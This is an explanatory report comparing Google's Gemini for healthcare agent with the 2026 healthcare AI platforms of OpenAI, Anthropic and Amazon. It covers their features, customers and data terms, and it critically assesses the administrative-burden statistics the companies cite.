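# Google's Gemini for healthcare compared with the 2026 healthcare AI platforms of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI

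## The November 2026 launch and the hospital systems behind it

Gemini for healthcare is an AI agent that Google Cloud built for US hospitals and health insurers. An agent is an AI model that plans the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. Google Cloud launched Gemini for healthcare on November 10, 2026 as a preview, which early customers can test before the normal release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini for healthcare puts focus 'back on human health'* that the agent works across the record, billing and insurance systems its customers already run.

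Google named seven launch customers in its announcement: Northwell Health, HCA Healthcare, Hartford HealthCare, Stanford School of Medicine, Optum, Highmark Health and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts. They include providers (the hospitals, clinics and clinicians that deliver care) and payers (the health insurers and public programmes that pay for it). Highmark is both, since it owns an insurer and the Allegheny Health Network hospitals (Gioino, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*). The preview is open to customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, according to *Google Cloud launches Gemini for Healthcare in preview* (Daws, 2026).

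In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, published the same day, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), argued that a general AI model is not enough for this industry because patient records, coverage policies and clinical evidence sit in systems that do not work together. Google's solution is what Kurian calls an orchestration layer, software that coordinates work between those systems. For now, it reads records from Epic and Oracle Health, the main US vendors of hospital record software, but does not write back to them, so a doctor or nurse still makes any change to a patient's chart.

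### Four launches in ten months

A day after the launch, Hughes (2026) described Google as the "latest big tech company" with an agentic AI platform specific to healthcare, in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, published by the trade publication Healthcare Dive. An agentic platform is a product on which an organisation builds, connects and runs agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had announced healthcare products earlier in the year. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) reported that Amazon's followed the January launches from OpenAI and Anthropic, and described all three products as made for healthcare professionals. Pennic (2026), in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer*, listed Google's intended customers as health systems, medical groups and health plans.

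| Date in 2026 | Product | Company | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | OpenAI for Healthcare | OpenAI | Healthcare professionals and their organisations |
| January 11 | Claude for Healthcare | Anthropic | Healthcare professionals and their organisations |
| March 5 | Amazon Connect Health | Amazon Web Services | Providers, and the patients who call them |
| November 10 | Gemini for healthcare | Google Cloud | Health systems, medical groups and health plans |

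OpenAI's entry is easy to confuse with ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from the same month that lets patients connect their medical records and health app data. Digital Health's *Anthropic and Google follow OpenAI to launch healthcare AI* (2026) treats that consumer launch as the first in the sequence. It also includes Google in the January group because Google announced its own healthcare tools that month.

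Google comes last in the table if one counts from the launch of its packaged healthcare agent, but it was already offering products to hospitals before then. On March 5, the day of Amazon's launch, Gupta (2026) was already promoting Gemini-powered agents to hospitals on Google Cloud's behalf in *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action*. Two older Google products for the industry, Vertex AI Search for Healthcare and the Healthcare Data Engine, reached general availability (release for normal use) in October 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Administrative Burden on Healthcare Workers Leads to Burnout* (2024). In November 2026, Google put a packaged healthcare agent on sale under one name, as it had already done for government, financial services and legal work.

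### One visit and one bill

A single case shows the fragmentation that Kurian describes. Suppose a man with recurring abdominal pain telephones a specialist's clinic for an appointment.

The clerk who answers opens the scheduling system, which holds the clinic's calendar and the man's contact and insurance details. The clerk also needs to know whether his plan is active, whether the clinic is in the plan's network, and what he will owe. The payer keeps that information in its member records and the plan's benefits document. Amazon's product starts with this front-desk work. It confirms a caller's identity against the clinic's records, and a preview feature lets patients book, move or cancel appointments by voice while the software verifies their insurance.

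On the day of the visit, the specialist opens the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a provider keeps patient charts. It holds whatever history, diagnoses, treatment plans, progress notes and test results this provider has for the man. If he went to another hospital's emergency room last winter, the scan from that visit may be only in that hospital's EHR. John D'Angelo, an emergency physician who now runs Northwell, told Gioino that the doctor then has to either search for the missing information or make assumptions. That can mean ordering a CT scan without knowing that the patient has already had four for the same condition.

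Hospitals can share such data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for exchanging health data. It divides a chart into standard units, such as one medication order or one laboratory result, so a program can request a unit from any EHR that supports the standard and interpret the reply. FHIR does not specify who may request data. It can transfer the free-text notes in which doctors record much of their reasoning, but it does not organize their contents, so a person or program still has to read them.

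The specialist decides that the man needs a CT scan, so the clinic now has to consider both clinical guidelines and coverage policies. Clinical guidelines, issued by medical societies and publishers, describe good care for a condition. Google's product can search several of these, including guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the BMJ. Coverage policies are the payer's rules about when it will pay. They vary between insurers and may not match the guidelines. The American Hospital Association's *Making Health Care More Affordable* (2026) asks for common standards behind both the software that advises clinicians and the rules that payers apply. If the man's plan requires prior authorization, the payer's approval before certain treatments, someone at the clinic must find the relevant facts in his chart, compare them with the policy and submit them.

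After the scan, clinic staff translate the visit into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the billing system sends the payer a claim, an itemised request for payment. Many claims go through a clearinghouse, a company that checks them and passes them on. The payer's claims staff enter the claim into their own system, compare the charges with the patient's records, and work out eligibility and the rate of payment. The payer then pays or denies the claim. If it denies the claim, clinic staff reopen the chart, reread the policy and appeal. D'Angelo said that Northwell has about 400 employees whose only job is to fight denials, and that they overturn more than 90% of them. TechTarget, citing American Hospital Association figures, reported that hospitals nationwide spent $43 billion in 2025 pursuing payment for care they had already delivered.

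By this point the man's case has involved a scheduling system, the EHRs of two hospitals, a set of guidelines, a coverage policy and claims software on both sides. Much of the time, a person moved the facts from one to the next by retyping them, attaching documents or reading them out over the phone. "Humans are acting as an integration layer today," Aashima Gupta, Google Cloud's global director of healthcare strategy, told Gioino.

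To take over some of that carrying, an agent needs access to other systems and instructions for the task. A connector lets the agent read from or act in another system, so with a connector to the EHR it can open the man's chart. A skill is a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task. A skill for reviewing medical necessity would specify which parts of the chart bear on a CT scan, which policy to compare them with, and what the finished file should contain. Google provides some skills, and customers can write others to fit their own procedures. Pennic wrote that Google's connectors inherit the permissions each user already has in the source system. A billing clerk should therefore see no more through the agent than without it.

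### The burden that the companies cite

Kurian claimed in the launch post that clinicians must spend nearly 28 hours a week "manually reconciling information", and Pennic repeated the claim in similar terms. The figure comes from Google Cloud's *Measuring the administrative burden on U.S. healthcare workers* (2024), where it covers a much broader range of work.

The Harris Poll, a US polling firm, ran the survey online from August 26 to September 9, 2024, "on behalf of Google", the usual wording when a client commissions and pays for a poll. It questioned 821 people who work for providers, 209 who work for payers, and 2,079 members of the public. The provider group included clinicians, medical office staff, administrators and top executives. Google published the results on the day it announced the general availability of its two earlier healthcare products. It has therefore used the figure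 to promote its products from the start, which doesn't make the figure wrong but is a reason to look at how Harris arrived at it.

Harris showed respondents a list of administrative tasks and had them tick those they perform every week, then enter the hours they spend on each. Unticked tasks counted as zero. Harris added up the hours and capped each person's total at 60. Executives and administrators ticked the tasks that staff at their facility perform, and Google Cloud does not make clear whether their estimates are included in the clinicians' average.

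The 28-hour total adds up separate guesses made from memory, not timed measurements, and it is probably too high because tasks overlap. A doctor might reasonably count the same half hour as both writing up a procedure and keeping the patient's record accurate. The published margin of error, plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, applies to percentages drawn from the whole provider sample, not to the hours. Google Cloud discloses the number of clinicians in the sample only on request.

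The survey's task list for providers covers records, insurance forms, referrals, care plans, follow-up calls to patients, talks with pharmacists and other specialists, work with translators, prescription and laboratory requests, the clinician's own diary, and the ordering and storage of supplies. Clinicians spend 3.8 hours a week keeping patient records and 2.8 documenting procedures and treatments. These two tasks are the core of what most people would call paperwork, but they make up less than a quarter of the total. Reconciling information between systems is not on the list. Some of that work must be counted under other tasks, since a referral or an insurance form often means searching several systems, but the survey cannot show how much.

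Google's earlier descriptions were closer to the data. Google Cloud (2024) wrote of "administrative tasks" and also reported 34 hours a week for medical office workers and 36 for payers' claims staff, including about 10 on prior authorization. Gupta (2024), in *How gen AI can help doctors and nurses ease their administrative workloads*, put the clinicians' share at more than a third of the working week, which is cautious, since 28 hours would be 70% of a 40-hour week and nearly half of a 60-hour one. The survey supports the claim that clinicians feel they lose a large part of the week to administration, but not that they lose 28 hours to disconnected software. An agent that only gathers and compares records could not save them all 28 hours.

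The other figure in the launch coverage is larger but less well supported. Gioino, rather than Google, cited an American Hospital Association estimate that administrative costs make up 25% to 35% of US health spending. The estimate appears in one sentence of the seven-page *Making Health Care More Affordable*, and the association gives no source or method for it. The association represents hospitals and lobbies for them. It issued the document in June 2026, when lawmakers were criticising hospitals over rising costs, as Southwick (2026) reported in *Hospitals offer roadmap to cut healthcare costs*. The same page recommends lighter regulation and asks insurers to take over collecting patients' share of the bill, and a high estimate of administrative costs supports both requests.

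The estimate also has a wide scope, covering staff and technology for regulatory compliance, quality reporting, cybersecurity, contract negotiation with insurers, billing, prior authorization, and the data analysis that some payment schemes require. An agent that assembles records might shorten the billing and authorization work, but it would do little to reduce the number of reports that regulators require or change the terms of a contract with an insurer. Because the 25% to 35% includes technology, it also includes whatever a hospital pays for Gemini for healthcare or a rival product, so the software lowers the total only if it saves more in staff time and other systems than it costs.

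## How Gemini for healthcare works

Gemini for healthcare is a specialised edition of the Gemini agent, a general assistant for office work. Google Cloud introduced the general agent on October 8, 2026, about a month before the hospital launch. The general agent provides planning, memory and access to AI models. The healthcare edition adds instructions for hospital and insurance tasks, links to the systems that hold charts and coverage rules, and agents from outside partners.

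### The general agent underneath

A user gives the Gemini agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone preparing for a meeting. They can ask the agent for a briefing and come back when it is ready, instead of searching emails, finding the right documents, checking the latest figures in a spreadsheet and putting it all together themselves.

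Such agents generally work in a loop. The software gives an AI model the goal and a list of tools it can call. The model replies with a request, such as a search of the user's email for a project name. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which makes another request or, once it has enough information, writes the answer. The Gemini agent can also write and run code, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026), so it can calculate a total or convert a file when none of its tools can.

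People can use the Gemini agent in the Gemini Enterprise app, Google Workspace and third-party services (Li, 2026, *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*). The agent keeps one set of memories and context across all of them (Dotson, 2026, *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*), so a user who starts a task on a laptop can continue it on a phone.

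For larger jobs, the agent can pass parts of the work to sub-agents. Each has its own area of expertise, storage and company email address, but can access only the context that the user or the user's team provides. That restriction would be useful in a hospital, because a sub-agent estimating a patient's bill doesn't need the notes from a psychiatric consultation.

The general agent was in private preview for enterprise customers when it was announced, and Sood cautioned that its reliability on complicated tasks was still unproven. Kurian (2026) announced versions for financial services and legal teams the same day in *Gemini at Work 2026*. The healthcare edition came 33 days later, so its first customers are testing hospital software built on an agent that is almost as new.

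### The five skills

Pennic divided Gemini for healthcare into four layers: skills, connectors, partner agents, and a governed platform with a choice of models. The skills are the layer most specific to healthcare, because they contain the procedures for particular hospital and insurance tasks.

Constantin reported that the product comes with five skills, and Pennic named four of them. The fifth is most likely preparing prior authorization requests and appeals, which the Japanese technology site HelenTech listed with the others in *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), its account of Google's announcement. This fits Gioino's list of the product's functions, which includes both preparing and reviewing prior authorizations.

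| Skill | Who uses it | What the agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| Chart synthesis | Clinicians | One history drawn from the EHR and outside records, with current and resolved problems, allergies, and discrepancies between medication lists |
| Appointment preparation | Clinicians and clinic staff | Recent events, current medicines, and any unfinished tests or consent forms |
| Prior authorization and appeals (probable fifth skill) | Provider staff | Chart evidence arranged to fit the payer's policy, a warning about gaps in the paperwork, and a draft appeal if the payer refuses |
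| Medical necessity review | A payer's reviewers | An incoming request set against the medical policy, with each finding traceable to the policy or the submitted documents |
| Benefit determination | A payer's member services staff | Whether a provider is in the plan's network and what the member will owe, with each step of the working |

The benefit determination skill directs the agent to the booklet that sets out the plan's benefits and has it show its calculation line by line. Suppose the man with abdominal pain asks his insurer what he will pay for a CT scan with an agreed price of $900. He still has $400 of his deductible to pay, which is the amount a member must spend before the plan contributes, and he then pays 20% of the remaining $500. He owes $400 plus $100, or $500 in total. If the agent has used last year's deductible, the clerk on the telephone has a chance to notice the error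 in the calculation before quoting the wrong figure.

Dotson described how customers write their own skills for the general agent. A user asks an agent to turn a task into a reusable template, then publishes the template to a registry that the whole company shares. A surgical department might do this with its checks before an operation, adding a rule that the summary must list every blood thinner and the date of the last dose. Someone who knows the procedure but cannot program could produce a first version this way.

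Pennic wrote that health systems and payers can "build and enforce" their own rules through skills. "Enforce" is a strong word, because the software gives a skill's instructions to a language model, which sometimes misses an instruction, especially in a long task. A hospital that needs a rule followed every time would want a separate check on the output. Mistakes also spread through the shared registry as easily as good practice, so each skill needs someone to keep it current, as hospitals already have for their written protocols.

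### Connectors and partner agents

The connectors supply the data that the skills need. Constantin listed health records, billing platforms, clinical guidelines and datasets from Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people over 65. Support for another EHR vendor, NextGen Healthcare, is due in the coming months. The general agent also connects to ordinary business software, including Salesforce, ServiceNow and the Snowflake and Databricks databases, many of which hospitals use. According to Pennic, customers do not have to move their data or reorganise their older databases first.

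A partner agent is software from another organisation that works alongside Google's. Pennic's example is the Oncology Guideline Assistant from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. A skill could tell the Gemini agent how to search the society's guidelines, but a partner agent lets the society that writes them also provide the tool that answers questions about them. This matters because cancer guidelines change often. Constantin reported that seven partners signed up on launch day, including GoodRx, which compares drug prices, and UiPath, which sells software that automates routine office tasks.

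Google also works with seven consulting and technology firms that set up custom workflows for customers: Accenture, Deloitte, Cognizant, PwC, KPMG, Slalom and Wipro. Their involvement suggests that a large health system should expect an installation project as well as a subscription, at least if it wants more than the five standard skills.

### The platform and its choice of models

The platform layer controls what each person can do, based on their role, and which AI model is used. Customers can choose models from Google or from two of its rivals in this market, Anthropic and OpenAI. The list seems to have grown quickly. In October, Dotson reported that the general agent offered Google's and Anthropic's models, with others to follow. By the healthcare launch in November, OpenAI's were available too.

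The platform also routes each task to a suitable model. Large models are generally slower and cost more to run, and much office work does not need them. Constantin reported that the platform sends simple administrative tasks to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work to models with stronger reasoning. For the general agent, Dotson named Gemini Flash as the small model for everyday jobs and Argon, Google's flagship at the time, as the model for long ones. For example, a small model might look up an appointment time, and a large one might compare three conflicting medication lists.

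Routing saves money only if the software sorts tasks correctly, and in a hospital the difficulty of a task is not always obvious from the request. A repeat prescription request sounds administrative, but it becomes a clinical question if the patient started an interacting drug last week, and a small model may not detect the problem. A hospital testing the preview would benefit from knowing which requests go to the cheaper models and whether it can override the choice.

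### One request, step by step

Suppose the man with abdominal pain has an appointment with the specialist at ten o'clock. The clinic keeps its charts in Epic. Last winter he went to the emergency room of a hospital that the clinic's health system has since bought and that still uses Oracle Health. The two records conflict. The clinic's chart lists no known allergies, but an emergency room nurse noted that he broke out in hives after an injection of contrast dye, the liquid that makes organs show up on many CT scans. The clinic's chart also lists daily ibuprofen, which the emergency doctor told him to stop taking.

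At 9:40, the specialist asks the agent for a summary of the next patient, without naming any system or document. The agent finds the patient on the clinic's schedule and selects the appointment preparation skill, probably along with chart synthesis, since his history is in two places. The skills specify what to collect: recent events, current medicines, unfinished tests, consent forms, active and resolved problems, and allergies.

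The agent then requests the records through its connectors to Epic and Oracle Health, using the specialist's permissions. If the man had gone to a hospital outside the health system that shares no records with this clinic, the agent would have no more access to his scan than the specialist has.

Each system has its own number for the man, so software must establish that the two charts belong to the same person before combining them in one summary. It usually does this using details such as name, date of birth and address. This is an old problem in hospital computing, and a serious one because a wrong match mixes two people's histories.

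Next, a model compares the records. This step needs a stronger model than the cheap one that found the appointment. The ibuprofen discrepancy is simple to find because both systems keep a medication list and only one of them includes the drug. The allergy is harder to find because the nurse typed it into a free-text note and nobody added it to the allergy list. The model has to read the note, recognise hives after contrast dye as a possible allergic reaction, and connect it with the empty allergy list in Epic.

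The specialist receives one summary, which flags both conflicts and gives a source for each finding. For the allergy conflict, it would cite both the clinic's chart and the nurse's note. The specialist opens the note, asks the man what happened, and decides whether a scan with contrast dye is safe. Because the agent cannot write to Epic, the specialist also corrects the chart by hand.

The citations make it easy to check what the summary contains, but they are little help in finding what it leaves out. If the model overlooked the nurse's note, the summary would list no known allergies and accurately cite the clinic's chart. To catch that error, someone would have to read the original notes, which is the work the summary is meant to save.

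Northwell's D'Angelo told Gioino that a doctor now spends 20 minutes at the computer for every 10 with a patient, "documenting, capturing stuff, looking up the old data, tracking things down". A summary like this one would reduce the time spent looking up old data and tracking things down, but not the time spent writing the note after the visit. D'Angelo did not say how much of the 20 minutes each task takes.

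### Price, customers and data

Customers pay either a fixed charge for each user (per seat) or according to how much they use. A fixed charge suits clinicians who would use the agent before every appointment. Paying by use may suit a department that needs it in bursts, such as an insurer's member services desk in January, when many plans renew and members call to ask about changes.

The seven launch customers are likely to want different parts of the product. Northwell, HCA and Hartford HealthCare run hospitals, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts is an insurer, and Highmark does both. Optum employs doctors and sells services to other providers and payers. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, also owns the largest US health insurer. Stanford School of Medicine is the only academic institution. Kurian said that Google built the platform by working directly with its healthcare customers. Some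 of the launch customers may therefore have helped design it, which is relevant when judging their executives' praise.

Google says that it never uses customer data to train its foundation models, the large general models that many of its products run on. This addresses a common fear among hospitals that details from their charts could resurface in a model that everyone uses. As Constantin reported it, the promise covers Google's own foundation models, so a hospital that selects a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would need to confirm that an equivalent commitment applies. The promise also allows the agent to store information for the customer's own benefit, as the general agent does when it retains memories and company context between tasks.

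### From medical search to a packaged agent

Google's earlier healthcare products were components customers could use to build their own software. In December 2023, Google began selling MedLM, a family of models tuned for medical questions. In October 2024, it released Vertex AI Search for Healthcare and the Healthcare Data Engine only to "allowlist customers", those it had approved. Google Cloud (2024) presented the search product as a tool for developers building assistive software for healthcare workers, and the Data Engine as a way for an organisation to create a single data platform that generative AI could run on.

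Google's earlier approach required a hospital to bring its data together, then build an application on top or pay someone else to do it. Gemini for healthcare comes with a ready-made application and reads the data through connectors, leaving it where it is. MedLM's medical specialisation was in the model itself, whereas the new product can run on general models and gets most of its specialisation from the skills, connectors and guidelines around them.

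In March 2025, Google added Gemini 2.0 to the models available in the search product, along with a feature that searches tables, charts and diagrams as well as text (Google Cloud, 2025). This is useful in medicine because results are often in charts or scanned forms. Early users included Meditech, which sells an EHR, and Suki, which makes an AI assistant for clinicians. Around the same time, Google's *How healthcare organizations are using generative AI search and agents* promoted Agentspace, which let companies connect agents to their data, define workflows and manage performance. Google later made Agentspace part of Gemini Enterprise, whose customers can now try the healthcare preview.

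By March 2026, several large companies were using Google's models to build their own agents. MedCity News' *CVS, Humana & More Are Turning to Google's AI Models* named CVS Health, Humana, Highmark, Quest Diagnostics and Waystar, whose uses ranged from patient engagement to billing. CVS was building Health100, a service that would give consumers a health assistant at any time and let them hold their own medical records. Google Cloud described such agents as working inside a "walled garden" of each organisation's verified data. Each project was built for one company's needs. Of the five companies, only Highmark is also a launch customer for the packaged agent that followed eight months later.

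## What counts as a healthcare-specific agentic platform

Hughes called Gemini for healthcare a "healthcare-specific agentic AI platform", which means that it is specific to healthcare, agentic, and a platform. A product can have one of these three properties without the others. For example, software that drafts clinical notes may be specific to healthcare without being agentic.

A product is agentic if the software, not its user, plans the steps and carries them out. For example, if a clerk appealing a denied CT scan pastes the denial letter and chart notes into a chatbot and gets back a draft, the clerk has done the planning and fetching. An agent would look up the policy, find the relevant notes, identify a missing test result, search for it, and then write the draft. A telephone menu also goes through several steps, but it isn't agentic because a programmer fixed their order in advance.

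A product can be healthcare-specific through its data, skills, training or contract terms. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires providers and payers to have a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA) with any vendor that handles their patient data. But a BAA on its own is weak evidence that a company designed a product for healthcare, since a hospital's accountants and cloud storage company may have to sign one too.

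A platform is something that customers and other firms can build on, for example by writing new skills, connecting new tools or embedding the software in another product. Changing settings, such as the opening hours that a phone agent reads out, doesn't count as building.

By these tests, all four products qualify as of December 2026, although Amazon's is mainly for software companies. OpenAI's and Amazon's only partly qualified as agentic when they launched.

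| Product | Agentic at launch | Agentic in December 2026 | What is specific to healthcare | Who can build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Healthcare | In the workspace, only for research tasks | Yes | Clinical search, links to Epic and public medical data, contract terms | Hospitals and software companies |
| Claude for Healthcare | Yes | Yes | Links to medical databases, two skills, contract terms | Hospitals, payers and software companies |
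| Amazon Connect Health | Mainly in a preview feature | Yes | Training, and functions designed for clinics | Mainly software companies |
| Gemini for healthcare | Yes, in preview | Yes, in preview | Skills, connectors and clinical guidelines | Customers and partner firms |

### OpenAI for Healthcare

OpenAI for Healthcare, launched on January 8, has two parts (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT for Healthcare is a workspace where a hospital's clinicians, administrators and researchers use ChatGPT under the hospital's control. The API (application programming interface) lets developers call OpenAI's models from their own software. Eight organisations were already adopting the workspace: AdventHealth, Baylor Scott & White Health, Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare, Memorial Sloan Kettering, Stanford Medicine Children's Health and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).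 HCA is now also a launch customer of Google's product.

A doctor can ask the workspace a clinical question and get an answer drawn from medical studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines, with the title, journal and date of each source. The hospital can also link its internal documents in Microsoft SharePoint, so that an answer about blood thinners before surgery reflects its own protocol. Staff share templates for discharge summaries, patient instructions and prior authorization letters, and administrators decide which roles can use which features. The more advanced features use credits from a pool that the hospital buys in its contract, according to OpenAI's customer help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

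OpenAI's healthcare offering was a platform from the first day because other companies were building products on its API. OpenAI named Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI among the companies that use it to build note-taking and scheduling software, so a hospital may be running OpenAI's models without having bought anything from OpenAI.

At its January launch, ChatGPT for Healthcare was OpenAI's business product with a medical search engine added. Its models were from the general GPT-5.2 family, although OpenAI reported that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model answers and that their feedback informed training. The launch-day feature list, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), marks only clinical search as exclusive to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Customers of OpenAI's business and university editions could get the rest, including a "Regulated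 Workspace" that turns off features unsuited to patient data.

Some medical publishers set a stricter standard for clinical software. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a gen AI workspace* describes an AI tool from Wolters Kluwer that answers only from the company's own expert-written, peer-reviewed material and has no access to the open web. Wolters Kluwer, which competes with OpenAI's clinical search, says this eliminates invented answers, but a model can still misread a good source. Still, a tool limited to an edited medical collection is more specific to medicine than a general model with a search tool.

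It is harder to decide whether the workspace was agentic in January. The templates do not make it agentic, because a clerk picks one, supplies the facts and gets back a draft. OpenAI's Agent feature could plan a task with several steps, use websites and connected tools, and act in other systems, but OpenAI left it out of the healthcare workspace's standard functions. An administrator could switch it on only for work that involved no patient data, and OpenAI warned of unintended actions and exposure of sensitive information.

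The best evidence that the workspace was agentic is its Deep Research feature, which runs a series of searches on a question, reads the results and writes a report. In this workspace, it could search only OpenAI's own index of the web. A pharmacist who used it to investigate a drug interaction could fairly have called it agentic. For work on a patient's case, such as assembling a prior authorization request, the workspace could consult connected documents and draft the text, but staff had to run the process.

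OpenAI closed most of this gap during the year. When its healthcare workspace launched in January, Fierce Healthcare found it unclear whether the workspace could connect to EHRs. On March 27, OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) still barred customers of the API and the ordinary business edition from using agent mode or the coding agent Codex with patient data in ChatGPT, but the healthcare workspace had a separate guide. On September 1, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the workspace was gaining a link to Epic records, a plugin for nine public medical sources, and the use under a BAA of Codex and ChatGPT Work, a tool for producing reports and analyses. UCSF is testing the Epic link as a pilot partner.

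By November, customers could also use patient data with agents that their own staff build, share and publish in the workspace, according to OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*. The BAA now also covers skills, as well as plugins that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models find and call outside tools and data sources. With these additions, the workspace meets the agentic test for patient care as well as for research.

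### Claude for Healthcare

In January, Anthropic added healthcare features to Claude, its general assistant. It introduced connectors to Medicare's coverage rules, the ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the national registry of providers. It also released two skills. One helps programmers write software that exchanges data through FHIR. The other is a sample procedure, adaptable to each organisation's policies, for reviewing prior authorization requests.

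Claude was agentic from the start. In Anthropic's example, a payer asks it to review a prior authorization request. Claude retrieves the coverage requirements from Medicare's database or the payer's own policy, checks them against the patient's records, and proposes a decision with supporting material for the payer to review. The new connectors supply reference information rather than patient records, which have to reach Claude another way, such as an upload or a link the organisation sets up itself.

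Companies can build their own products on Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, which satisfies the platform test. Anthropic listed more than a dozen consulting and technology firms for customers that want help. Five of them (Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Slalom) also set up Google's product.

Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency* named Banner Health, Stanford Healthcare and four drug companies among the organisations already using Claude models for work including clinical documentation, regulatory submissions and analysis of clinical trials. Since they were using Claude before the announcement, the list shows demand for Anthropic's models more than for the new healthcare features. Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* treats Claude for Healthcare as a platform similar to OpenAI's.

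Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, told Fierce Healthcare that "these are not new models or even new products" and called the launch a coherent set of connectors. The same article reported that Anthropic claimed to have trained models specifically for healthcare and life sciences tasks, but the company's announcement credited recent improvements in Claude's general intelligence.

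The connectors and skills are also open to every Claude subscriber, including individuals on the Pro and Max plans, so a student learning medical billing can use the same code lookup as Banner Health. Unlike the student, a hospital also gets a BAA and a version of Claude that Anthropic has configured for patient data. Claude for Healthcare is therefore a set of features and a contract, and Kauderer-Abrams was right not to call it a new product.

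Anthropic's product is closer to its rivals than it might seem, because all three companies put a medical layer on a general assistant. OpenAI's workspace had its own name but only one exclusive function at launch. Gemini for healthcare extends a general agent, although Kurian called it a "purpose-built industry solution". A hospital would learn more from how much the medical layer adds than from the product's name. Anthropic's added little in January, when a hospital without programmers could use only one of the two skills, and that one was a sample.

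Since then, Anthropic has made more of Claude usable with patient data. By early December, eligible customers could accept a BAA online without negotiating with the sales or legal teams, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. The agreement can also cover Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for office work, when they run on a user's own computer. Only customers with an Anthropic account team can get that extension, and those who adopt it lose access to the cloud versions of both tools.

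### Amazon Connect Health

Amazon Connect Health is a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and grew out of Amazon Connect, the call-centre software that AWS has sold since 2017. AWS showed early versions of two functions at its conference in December 2025, according to TechTarget's *AWS Unveils Amazon Connect Health*. It launched the product with five functions on March 5.

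AWS sells a set of functions, each for a particular job, whereas its rivals started with a general assistant. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026) gives the functions' status at launch, and AWS's current product page, *Amazon Connect Health*, gives their status after the November 17 expansion.

| Function | What it does | March 5 | After November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
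| Patient verification | Confirms a caller's identity against the EHR | General availability | General availability |
| Appointment management | Books, moves and cancels visits | Preview | General availability |
| Prescription management | Takes refill and renewal requests | Not offered | General availability |
| Password reset | Sends a link to regain access to the patient portal | Not offered | General availability |
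| Information assistance | Answers questions about parking, directions and hours | Not offered | General availability |
| Ambient documentation | Listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note | General availability | General availability |
| Patient insights | Summarises a patient's history before a visit | Preview | Preview |
| Medical coding | Suggests billing codes from the note | Preview | Preview |

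Since the November expansion, one piece of software has coordinated the telephone functions throughout a call, Pennic (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. A patient can confirm their identity once, then book a follow-up visit, ask for a refill and reset a password in the same call. They can interrupt to change a date, and can finish an incomplete task in a later call. AWS initially built the telephone functions into Amazon Connect, but hospitals can now use them with their existing phone systems.

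AWS calls each of the five launch functions an agent, which is a loose use of the word. Ambient documentation turns a conversation into a note, and medical coding turns a note into a list of codes. Both may save a lot of work, but neither involves much planning. Appointment management is a better fit. Naji Shafi, who directs healthcare AI at AWS, told TechTarget that the software confirms who the patient is, checks their insurance, compares the patient's availability with the provider's, and books the visit during the call. In March, that function was still in preview. The November release meets the agentic test more clearly, because the software has to move between a caller's tasks in whatever order they come up.

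Amazon has the best case for calling its product healthcare-specific. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health* describes additional training with real-world data and guidelines from healthcare experts. Most of the product's functions would be useless outside a clinic. For instance, the patient insights function looks for chronic conditions that a doctor should record again because they affect how much some health plans receive for the patient's care.

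Amazon's product meets the platform test more clearly for software companies than for hospitals. Software companies can embed the documentation, coding and patient history functions in their own products through a software development kit, a package of code for programmers. The EHR vendors Netsmart, Veradigm and Greenway Health were among the launch customers. Hospitals have less freedom with the telephone functions. They can set their own identity checks, scheduling rules and limits on what the software books directly, but they have to choose from the tasks AWS offers.

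The other launch customers were UC San Diego Health, the addiction treatment provider Pelago, and One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics. One Medical has used the product on more than a million visits, which shows that the note-taking works at scale, but Amazon bought the chain in 2023, so this is little evidence of outside demand. Temple Health in Philadelphia went live in June and helped shape the November expansion, but its experience so far is mainly with identity checks. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Joseph Alfonsi, who runs patient access at Temple, told AWS that the software verifies patients on thousands of calls a week and that Temple looks forward to adding prescriptions, passwords and general questions. Most of the telephone functions became generally available only in mid-November.

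### Consumer tools with similar names

OpenAI announced its consumer product, ChatGPT Health, in the same week as ChatGPT for Healthcare. At an event for its user community, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as a dedicated space with extra privacy protections. Patients decide what to put into ChatGPT Health, while a hospital using ChatGPT for Healthcare decides what its staff can do in it and signs a contract with OpenAI about the data.

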